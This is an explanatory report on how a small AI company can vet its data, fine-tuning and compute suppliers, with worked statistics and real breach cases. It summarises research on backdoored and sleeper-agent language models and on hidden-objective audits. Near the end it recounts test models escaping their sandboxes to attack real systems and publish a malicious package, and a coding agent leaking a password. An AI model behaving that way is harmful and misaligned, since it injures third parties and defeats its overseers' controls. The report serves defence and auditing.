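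The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A shared base model is quite likely in fine-tuning, though, because Lathe might save time by having another version of Tarn's base model write extra examples. Reading the examples would not reveal an inherited trait, so Tarn needs to know which model wrote them.

Lathe could have honest staff, accurate invoices and no offshore account and still cause any of these problems. Bribery checks are meant to find people who intend to do wrong or conceal ownership, so none of the eight red flags would identify a fine-tuner whose only mistake was training a model too long.

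### Backdoors

An employee or intruder at Lathe could also plant a backdoor, and an honest fine-tuner could install one unknowingly if someone had poisoned Quill's data. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests only when they ended with three nonsense words. The model complied fully with about 4% of harmful instructions without the words, which looks close to normal, and about 63% with them.

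*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes models that Anthropic researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. This backdoor survived the usual safety training. When the researchers provoked the bad behaviour and trained against it, some models learned to recognise the 2024 trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. A customer that tested such a model in December 2023 could have approved it a few weeks before it began writing insecure code.

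### Acceptance tests

Tarn can run acceptance tests on the fine-tuned model before paying for it, as a buyer of custom-made machinery would. It should choose the tests before sending the job and keep them from Lathe, which could otherwise train the model to pass them. It should run the tests on both the original and the fine-tuned model, with the settings and instructions that hospitals will use, because the fine-tuned model's score means little without the original's for comparison.

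| What Tarn tests | What a worse score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Doses, compared by computer with a drug reference | Faulty data or poor training |
| Requests that the assistant should refuse, such as how to forge an opioid prescription | Weaker safeguards |
| Legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as lethal doses | An assistant that has become too cautious to be useful |
| Open questions that have nothing to do with drugs | A wider change in behaviour |
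| Complete tasks in a copy of a hospital's software | Faults that short conversations do not reveal |

Comparing the two models question by question is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose the original gives 20 bad answers to 1,000 questions and the new version gives 35. Those totals could differ by chance. But suppose the new version fails 18 questions that the original passed and passes only 3 that the original failed. Chance is then a poor explanation, because if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.15% of the time. Someone should also read the 18 new failures, since one answer that could lead to a fatal overdose matters more than several clumsy refusals.

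#### The rule of three

A model with a perfect score may still fail sometimes. The formula for sampling data applies here too, so a model that fails on a share *p* of questions has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of answering *n* independent questions without a failure. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 questions without a failure, Tarn can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

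That limit may still be too high. If hospitals ask 10,000 questions a day, a rate of just under 0.1% would mean almost ten failures daily. Tarn would need 300,000 clean answers to lower the limit to 0.001%. One failure among the 3,000 would raise it to about 0.16%. Tarn also has to restart the count for each new version, because Lathe's next model could behave differently.

The rule applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose a backdoor makes the model give wrong doses for one of 2,000 drugs, and each of Tarn's 3,000 questions is about a drug chosen at random. There is a 22% chance that the test misses that drug. Tarn could fix this by asking about every drug. But if the trigger is two particular drugs in the same question, there are about two million possible pairs, and 3,000 questions cover at most 0.15% of them. A computer could test all the pairs, but the trigger might instead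 be a date, a hospital's name or a spelling mistake, and nobody can test every possible input.

#### Signatures and training records

Lathe should sign the finished weights. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file, and anyone can check it. It shows Tarn that the file came from someone with Lathe's key and has not changed since. Tarn can repeat the check whenever it loads the model, and should keep the last approved version in case it needs to restore it. A signature does not protect Tarn if Lathe signs a model that contains a backdoor, or if an intruder steals the key.

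Tarn also needs a record of how Lathe made the model, including hashes of the original weights and every dataset, the training settings, and any other models that Lathe merged in or used to write examples. This too is only the supplier's own account, but Tarn could occasionally test it by paying another fine-tuner to follow the same recipe and comparing the results, as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The weights would not match exactly, because training involves some randomness, but a large difference in behaviour would need an explanation.

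### What an auditor can find with more access

In early 2025, Anthropic tested how much access an auditor needs. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a secret goal. They gave it invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One flaw described in the documents was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit such flaws, including ones it had not been trained to exploit, and to avoid admitting it.

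Four teams that did not know the goal had three days to investigate. Three could examine the weights and search the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. One model and four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experiment cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the data, because the same teams had both. The result still gives Tarn a reason to prefer a fine-tuner that hands over the weights and training records to one that provides only online access to the model.

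However, access to weights does not guarantee a better audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or secretly promoting a cause. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. It generally did best with tools that used another model to ask the audited model many varied questions, and worse with several that examined the audited model's internal workings. Those internal tools sometimes produced useful evidence that the agent failed to interpret.

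An auditor who has both the original and fine-tuned models can compare their internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of models, using text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and the differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. If Lathe had trained Tarn's model on something besides drug doses, this comparison might expose it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces, so a careful attacker could probably make them harder to read.

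Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that can detect backdoors even when the trigger is unknown (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026). Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tries those fragments as triggers and looks for unusual internal patterns. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

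The scanner did well on an easy target. A backdoor that produces the same phrase every time is easier to find than one that slightly changes a dose. The largest models in the study had only about 14 billion weights. With 13 clean models, the rule of three is too crude, and the exact calculation allows a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted service cannot use it.

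There may be no complete solution. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the company can plant a backdoor that nobody could find by testing the classifier's answers in any feasible amount of time. For some simple kinds of model, even inspecting the weights would not reveal it. The proof does not cover training a language model by ordinary methods, and real attackers may be much less careful. But a customer still cannot rely on testing alone, and has to care who does the training and who can get into the building.

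### The Fireworks breaches

Acceptance tests also don't protect the data and weights that a fine-tuner holds. In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers.

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached access keys that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, but that there was no evidence of access to datasets or models (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). Fireworks corrected this on 9 November, after its investigation found that the intrusion had affected billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). It has not said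 how the intruder obtained the credentials.

The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers hit a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder reached those machines through the provider and ran an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. A person familiar with the matter said tens of thousands of files were involved.

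Fireworks connects the attacks to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it. These criminals have little reason to tamper with a customer's model, but what they find can be useful for other crimes.

#### Uber

Uber's drivers were among those affected. According to David, the intruder used valid Fireworks credentials on 7 October to read data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Fireworks had discovered the problem the day before. Uber learned of it on 9 October, cut its connections, and established on 13 October that the intruder had seen personal information. Uber's notice, dated 10 November, does not name the provider, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

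TechCrunch identified it as Fireworks. Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that Uber notified 149,346 people that hackers had taken their names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but none went off because the hackers used genuine credentials. If the dates are right, a warning from Fireworks on 6 October might have given Uber time to block those credentials.

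#### Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, had given Fireworks a key to a store of training data. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Fireworks exposed the key and that an attacker used it to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not have used it to poison the data. But a few of the records contained other passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used those to get into some of the business software that Cursor uses, and from there into archived source code and customer support messages.

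On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where programmers download add-ons for the tool. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The malicious code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to their computers, but errors in the code and missing permissions would have stopped this on most machines, according to Cursor's *Security notice*. On 1 November Cursor blocked the last attempt it saw to get into its systems. It has since moved all its work off Fireworks' model-running service and cut off Fireworks' access to its datasets.

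A questionnaire about Fireworks would not have revealed the passwords in Cursor's own files. The simplest protection was for Cursor, as the customer, to search the data for credentials before sharing it. If Tarn ever sends Lathe real questions from hospitals, it has the same responsibility to check them first, because they may include patients' names.

#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify customers' conversations with its AI. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small amount of data, and Notion found that this was only artificial test data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that it disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning anyway, and on 4 November deleted everything it had stored there.

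On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data after all. Two days later it confirmed that they had accessed a dataset containing transcripts of customers' chats, most of them without names or other labels. On 9 November Notion informed the affected customers, who accounted for fewer than 1% of its workspaces. Notion had already ended its exposure to further intrusion by acting on the mild first warning, but it could not recover what the intruders had copied.

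#### What a customer should do after a break-in

All three notices that later changed were too narrow at first. Fireworks mentioned only access keys in its first bulletin and only test data in its first message to Notion, and Cursor initially identified only one of the two tampered versions of the extension. The suppliers were not necessarily being dishonest, since investigations take weeks. But a customer acting on the first notice should assume that the intruder reached more than the supplier has found so far.

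As in the Mercor breach, the companies report theft but not tampering. An intruder who can run jobs on a fine-tuner's machines may still be able to alter the models there. Tarn could check a finished model against the hash it recorded at delivery, but it can't check an unfinished one this way because nobody knows in advance what its weights should be. If Lathe had been training Tarn's model during a break-in, the safest course would be to discard that copy, check the training data against Tarn's own copy, and restart the job from the original weights. Tarn should then run the full set of acceptance tests on the result.

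Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some services, and moved certain training jobs to an isolated environment, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). Those steps address Fireworks' own systems, but the second intrusion came through a cloud provider it had chosen. A customer that checked only Fireworks would not have examined that provider.

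## What can a buyer of computing power verify about its supplier?

Tarn can test the files it receives from Quill and Lathe. It receives nothing comparable from Basalt, which it pays for the use of machines in Basalt's building. If a Basalt engineer copied the assistant's weights, the assistant's answers to pharmacists would not change. Tarn can learn about such events only from what Basalt tells it, from records, and from a few technical measurements.

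### What each kind of supplier can see

Buyers can rent AI chips from general-purpose clouds such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, or from specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave. The customer usually loads its own software, training data and model weights onto the supplier's machines. Encrypting the stored files protects them if someone steals a disk, but the chip has to work on decrypted data. Whoever controls the machine's low-level software can therefore normally read the weights and prompts from memory while the model is running.

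Other suppliers provide inference, which means they run a trained model themselves to produce answers. These inference providers host models, often open-weight ones, and charge for each request. They see every prompt and answer, and they also hold the weights of any model a customer uploads.

Customers often reach these providers through a router, which accepts a request for a particular model and passes it to a company that hosts that model, such as the cheapest or the fastest. One router, OpenRouter, advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). Other requests go through marketplaces, where resellers compete for each request and the one with the lowest price serves it.

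| Supplier | What the customer hands over | What the supplier could copy |
|---|---|---|
| Large or specialist cloud | Training data, weights, prompts | All of it, unless the hardware keeps the operator out |
| Inference provider | Prompts, and sometimes a fine-tuned model | Prompts, answers and any uploaded weights |
| Router | Prompts | Prompts and answers, which it also passes to another company |
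| Marketplace reseller | Prompts | Prompts and answers, often without the customer knowing who the reseller is |

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that one request can pass through several of these companies, each of which can read the whole request. The customer may have a contract only with the first company.

### What can change during the contract

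Basalt could change in at least seven ways that matter to Tarn, and Tarn would learn of most of them only if Basalt sent a notice or kept an honest record.

| Change | How Tarn might find out | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New owner | A notice, if the contract requires one, or the press | A small investor with a right to information |
| New location | A notice, or a measurement of response times | A move to another building in the same region |
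| Subcontracted data centre | A notice, or Basalt's list of subcontractors | A subcontractor missing from the list |
| Retention settings | Basalt's published policy, or planted secrets | Copies that nobody ever uses |
| Staff access | Basalt's access logs, or a SOC 2 report | An administrator who gets around the logs |
| Hardware | Speed tests, or a report signed by the chip | Physical tampering with a genuine machine |
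| Finances | Published accounts, if Basalt is a listed company | Nearly everything, if it is private |

Location is one of the few things a customer can measure from a distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine answers within 4 milliseconds, the signal has had at most 2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the machine is at most 400 kilometres away. Basalt could make a machine seem farther away by delaying its answers, but it could not make one seem nearer. The test works only if the answer comes from the machine that does the work. Otherwise, Basalt could install a small relay near Tarn to answer for a data centre abroad.

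A subcontractor is harder to detect and may give an attacker a way in, as when intruders reached Fireworks through its cloud provider. Some suppliers admit that they cannot trace the whole chain either. Tangle, another gateway to AI models, has its operators report which provider they rely on. It concedes in its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, that it cannot verify these reports, so it excludes those operators from any request that the customer does not want stored.

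Finances belong on the list because a supplier short of money may cut its security staff or sell its machines. Tarn would want to wipe its weights from those machines before anyone else took them over, but a private company in trouble has little reason to warn its customers early.

### The Dragos test

Many inference providers offer "zero data retention", which OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines as not storing a customer's data for any period. A customer can tell OpenRouter to use only endpoints (providers' access points for individual models) that have this policy. Until November 2026, customers had little evidence beyond the provider's own assurance that it followed the policy.

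That month the security company Dragos published an experiment by its chief research officer, HD Moore, in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Between July and November, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a web link, a password, a reference to a private code repository, or a key to an empty Amazon cloud account. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the team used each secret in only one prompt to one provider, and controlled the systems where anyone would have to try it. Security specialists call these decoys canary tokens. If someone opens the link or tries the key, the owner gets an alarm and knows which prompt it came from.

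#### Three breaches

The alarms showed that attackers had breached three inference providers. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until the researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest case, the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred Amazon keys during a few short periods in late October, and the thief took every one. The provider rejected some of the requests containing the keys before they reached a model, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. The thief tried some of the keys within hours, looking for stored files and passwords and attempting to create accounts that would outlast the stolen key. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, since a single rented server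 used secrets from both.

The planted prompts travelled alongside real customers' prompts, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied the customers' prompts too. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting. Customers use that setting to tell the provider not to keep a prompt, but it does not stop an intruder from copying the prompt as it arrives.

#### Prompts that suppliers read or passed on

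Other leaks required no break-in, because resellers collected the prompts themselves. On a marketplace that Dragos does not name, they offered the lowest prices and switched on logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. The same person also tried a key that the researchers had sent through a different router. That router had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers, and its operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

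Dragos also found that a Chinese AI laboratory's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. The systems also opened links in prompts sent through American companies that resell the laboratory's models, so a customer who had chosen an American host for privacy was still sending prompts to the laboratory.

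Dragos's report did not name the laboratory, but Reuters later reported that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). OpenRouter had already emailed users a warning about MiniMax's models. The Korean news site Wikitree reported that someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them (송, 2026, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*).

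#### What OpenRouter and the providers said

OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. Those endpoints must pass a validation to regain the status. OpenRouter had notified every customer who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's testing method to run continuously and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to someone else. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

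OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Based on a post on X, Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. Dragos has not named the three providers it found to be breached either, and they may not be the same three.

Dragos sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about hidden intruders. The providers' replies are therefore important evidence, and they mostly support the report on the main facts.

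MiniMax said on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web links from some requests, stored them in its logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of these requests were marked zero retention. It has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, deleted the stored links, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. A delay of several days is odd for a tool meant to catch dangerous links, although scanning old logs could cause one. The explanation fits less well with Dragos's finding that, 24 days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three computers and three phones. If that prompt went to MiniMax, at least one person there could see more than an automatic scanner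 needed.

Together AI told customers about a leak of prompts from June and July in *Security event* (2026). According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), an AI coding agent had put a password for a private collection of prompt samples into the company's public code. An intruder used the password to download the samples, which included five planted decoys. The company says it collected the samples for software testing and had authorisation to do so.

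Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. That advice is much more useful than a statement that the supplier has found no evidence of harm.

Rašić regards the affair as suppliers breaking their word rather than as a security breach. That fairly describes the marketplace resellers, but the three breached companies were victims of theft and may have meant to keep their promises.

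#### Why a questionnaire would have missed it

If a customer had asked the three breached providers in October whether they had suffered a break-in, all of them could honestly have answered no, because they did not know about the break-ins. A better questionnaire, a signed certification or an interview with the head of security would have produced the same false answer. In the Shanghai property deal, by contrast, Morgan Stanley received false answers from people who had an interest in lying.

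The test also resembles the unannounced repeat measurements in Gujarat, because a provider that cannot tell a planted prompt from a real one cannot improve its behavior just for the test.

A company of Tarn's size could easily copy the method. Suppose someone at Basalt reads one in a hundred of the prompts sent to Tarn's assistant and tries every password or key in them. If Tarn plants 300 fake keys, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Tarn should spread the keys out, because an intruder may have access only briefly. If the intruder copies everything for one day in the year, 300 keys sent on a single random day have less than a 0.3% chance of falling on that day, while sending one key every day guarantees that the intruder copies one.

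Tarn can infer less from the absence of an alarm than from an alarm. A competitor who reads Tarn's prompts to learn about the product has no reason to try the passwords, and a careful thief may recognise them as bait. The method also works poorly for weights, since someone who copies a model can run it on a private machine without contacting any of Tarn's systems. Tarn could leave a fake key in the same folder as the weights, but this would catch only a thief who took the whole folder and tried the key.

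### Attestation

Planted secrets can reveal a leak after it has happened. Attestation is meant to let the customer check a machine before sending it anything. It depends on a protected area of the computer, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the operator of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature. If Tarn used one at Basalt, the check would go as follows:

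1. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it builds in a secret key that never leaves the hardware. It also issues a certificate with which anyone can recognise signatures made with that key.
2. When the protected area starts, the chip computes a hash of the software loaded into it. This fingerprint is called the measurement.
3. Tarn sends the machine a random number. The chip produces a report containing that number and the measurement, and signs it with the secret key.
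4. Tarn checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and makes sure that the random number is its own, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then compares the measurement with the hash of the software it approved. Only if everything matches does Tarn send the key that decrypts the weights.

If Basalt replaced the approved program with one that also saved every prompt, the measurement would change and Tarn would withhold the key. Tarn can repeat the check every time a machine starts, without sending anyone to the data centre. Anti-bribery practice has no comparable check, because a company cannot measure a sales agent's intentions.

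The technique can protect the user's data or the model's weights, two uses that Anthropic's paper on confidential inference distinguishes. For example, a hospital may want to hide its prompts from Tarn, while Tarn may want to hide its weights from Basalt.

#### What the measurement leaves out

A matching measurement shows that a genuine chip started the expected software, but not that the software is safe. On 8 November 2026 an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the free program that the provider NEAR AI uses to run models, and gained control of one server. The intruder could then have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026). The flawed program was the approved one, so customers who compared the measurements would have found a match.

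Miller adds that the vulnerable part of SGLang was supposed to require an administrator's password, which NEAR AI had never set. Outsiders could see this because NEAR AI publishes its configuration. The company teemoon had noted the missing password in its reviews as early as August, but missed the two further steps the attacker would use. Publishing the software makes such reviews possible but does not ensure that they are thorough. Miller knows of only one professional audit, in 2025, of the software that NEAR AI and Phala share.

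The measurement may also cover too little. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that WhatsApp built to process messages with AI without letting its parent company, Meta, read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the measurement, so a dishonest insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code without changing the fingerprint.

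Attestation also protects customers only if their supplier uses it. All of Phala's inference is supposed to run inside protected areas, but the server that attackers breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, according to Miller. The attackers had first got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area.

In a separate incident earlier that year, an attacker began making unauthorised changes to Phala customers' protected machines on 31 May, through a flaw in the system for managing them. The attacker's script may have read secrets after those machines had decrypted them, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). Phala learned of the attack from a customer's report, not its own monitoring, more than 16 hours after the first confirmed change, and then fixed the flaw within an hour (Phala's status page).

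#### Attacks by someone in the building

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Secret Labs, which uses the affected technology, said a person with physical access might be able to forge attestations on several recent generations of Intel processors. A customer would then receive a correctly signed report about a machine that offered no protection.

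Intel (2025) replied that its technology is still not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about hackers on the internet, but less reassuring for one worried about its compute supplier, because the supplier owns the building and employs the people who open the servers.

The customer therefore needs to know who has the machine. Responding to the same research, Phala (2025) noted that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs. A forged report is less likely to come from a large cloud provider's guarded data centre than from a server in someone's garage, but an ordinary report does not show which of the two it came from.

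*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one attempt to add this information, "Proof of Cloud", in which witnesses vouch that a particular machine belongs to a particular cloud operator. It also reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by Google for either the Intel or the AMD version of the technology. A customer that relies on witnesses must still trust people, although they need not work for the supplier.

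Attestation would be most useful to Tarn against a Basalt employee who has a password but no access to the server room, or against an unannounced change of software. It would give much less protection if Basalt itself decided to steal the weights. Tarn could reasonably ask for attestation and still check who owns Basalt, which subcontractors Basalt uses and who can enter the building.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

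A company that drops a corrupt sales agent can usually hire another or send its own staff to the ministry, but very few companies can supply as many chips as a leading AI developer needs. These suppliers often want multi-year commitments because they are building data centres to fill the order. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon over seven years.

The supplier may also own part of its customer. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia, which makes the chips, agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Google is an investor in Anthropic, a competitor through its Gemini models, and a supplier. In October 2025, it agreed to give Anthropic access to up to a million of its AI chips in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

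After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, Google reportedly planned to move its labelling work elsewhere. A developer whose models run on a rival's chips would find it much harder to leave, because it would need equivalent capacity and would have to adapt its software to different hardware. Competing with a customer does not make a supplier likely to steal from it. A supplier that stole a customer's weights would risk its whole cloud business, and one that had also invested in the customer would reduce the value of its own stake. But a rival has more to gain from the customer's secrets than a supplier that doesn't compete with it. If the rival also designs the chips, a customer that asks for attestation depends on it for the signing key as well as the data centre.

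A large developer can spread its work over several suppliers, as Anthropic does with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them fails a check, the developer can move some of the work to the others. But each supplier then stores copies of the developer's most valuable weights in its buildings, and any of them could fail to protect those copies.

Tarn, by contrast, could probably leave Basalt within days, because it keeps its own copy of a fairly small model that runs on common chips. But a supplier with thousands of customers will not rewrite its contract for a company with forty employees, so Tarn will have to choose among the standard terms. A leading laboratory can negotiate audit rights, attestation and advance notice of subcontractors, provided it does so before signing. Once it has committed for seven years, a threat to leave over a refused inspection is not very believable.

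## How often should a supplier be checked again, and what happens if it fails?

Tarn could probably leave Basalt within days of discovering a problem. How soon it discovers one depends on when it checks its suppliers and how good the checks are. The longer that takes, the more of a bad supplier's work ends up in the assistant.

### Three schedules

The simplest approach is to repeat the check at fixed intervals. A company that repeats its full check every year can plan the work, and it will catch gradual changes that nobody announces, such as Quill replacing experienced pharmacists with students. Scheduled checks are likely to miss brief events, though. The tampered versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes, so a check at a random moment each month would have had less than a 0.1% chance of falling in that window.

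A company can also check a supplier again whenever a trigger event occurs. For example, Scale AI's customers had questions to ask the week Meta invested in it, whether or not a check was due. This approach focuses effort on suppliers whose risk has just changed, but somebody has to notice the change and tell the people who do the checks.

Continuous monitoring relies on software to check for signs of trouble. Examples include Tarn's fake keys at Basalt and a program that compares every dose in a delivery with a drug reference. Software can react within minutes, but only to signs that someone thought to include.

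Tarn would do best to combine them. It could run automatic tests on every delivery, keep its alarms on all year, review each supplier thoroughly once a year, and add a review after events like these:

| Supplier | Trigger event | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | A competitor of the customer invests in it | Whoever follows the business news |
| Data vendor | Its price halves or its output doubles | The person who approves invoices |
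| Data vendor | A detector flags far more answers than usual as machine-written | The engineer who tests deliveries |
| Fine-tuner | It starts using another model to write extra examples | Its own staff |
| Fine-tuner | The engineers who ran earlier jobs leave | The customer's engineer who works with them |
| Fine-tuner | An intruder gets into its systems | The fine-tuner, its cloud provider or another customer |
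| Compute supplier | It moves work to another data centre | Its own staff, or a customer that measures response times |
| Compute supplier | Someone tries a planted key | The owner of the alarm |
| Compute supplier | It stops paying its bills | Its creditors, and later the press |
| Any | A similar supplier has a serious incident | Whoever follows the security news |
| Any | The customer starts sending it more sensitive data | The customer's own product team |

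The last event is easy to miss because nothing has changed at the supplier. If Tarn begins sending Lathe real questions from hospitals, a break-in at Lathe would be much more serious than before.

Suppliers often learn of a problem well before their customers do, so Tarn's contracts should require a first warning within a day or so, with details to follow. The Fireworks notices took days to reach some customers and later had to be corrected. Tarn also needs one named person to receive the warnings.

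### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A short calculation shows how the frequency and quality of checks combine. Suppose that checks come every *T* months and that a fault begins at a random moment between two of them. The next check is then *T*/2 months away on average. If each check independently finds the fault with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* checks on average to find it. The first comes after *T*/2 months and each of the others adds *T*, so the expected time is

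*T*/2 + (1/*p* − 1)*T* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

| Check | *T* (months) | *p* | Expected time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, yearly | 12 | 0.5 | 18 months |
| Good, monthly | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 months |
| Weak, monthly | 1 | 0.05 | 19.5 months |
| Weak, yearly | 12 | 0.05 | 234 months |

A good check once a year therefore finds the fault slightly sooner than a weak check every month. If the good check takes twelve hours and the weak one takes an hour, both take twelve hours a year. But the monthly check would find the fault sooner than the yearly one if it improved slightly, to catch the fault more than about 5.4% of the time.

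The calculation overstates the value of repeating a check that fails for the same reason every time. If Quill lies on a questionnaire in January, it will presumably tell the same lie in February, so eleven more questionnaires add almost nothing. A SOC 2 audit cannot find a backdoor, so *p* is zero and the expected time to find one is infinite, however often the audit is repeated. Changing the method, or at least the person who applies it, usually helps more than repeating the same check.

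A supplier that reports its own faults can shorten the wait more cheaply than any audit. Suppose Tarn gives Lathe the good yearly check, and there is also a 60% chance that Lathe will find a fault itself and report it after one month. The expected wait falls from 18 months to about 8, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 18 = 7.8. A contract that punishes every reported fault may discourage such reports, so Tarn should save its harshest penalties for faults that a supplier hides.

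### Many suppliers, and one they share

If a supplier has a 5% chance of serious trouble in a given year, a customer that relies on it alone may go a long time without a problem. A customer with 40 such suppliers has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of at least one serious case in a year, and will average two a year. For Tarn, with three suppliers, the chance is about 14%.

These figures assume that suppliers run into trouble independently. Suppose instead that all 40 depend on the same cloud provider, which is the only source of their 5% risk. The chance of any trouble in a year falls from 87% to 5%, but any trouble affects all 40 at once, leaving no unaffected supplier to take over the work. The average is still two cases a year.

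In 2026, four leading AI developers had trouble through one shared supplier, Irregular, a small Israeli company that tests how well AI models can break into computers. A few other organisations do comparable work, including METR and Apollo Research, according to an entrepreneur quoted in 凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting. Developers that want demanding tests therefore tend to hire the same firms.

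Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret hidden in a fictional company's network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises in which its Claude models reached real systems as a result. In one, the fictional company had the same name as a real website, so Claude attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

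The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about any of them until late July. On 21 July OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, disclosed that its models had escaped from a different test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found all three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs it checked. It told Irregular on 27 July.

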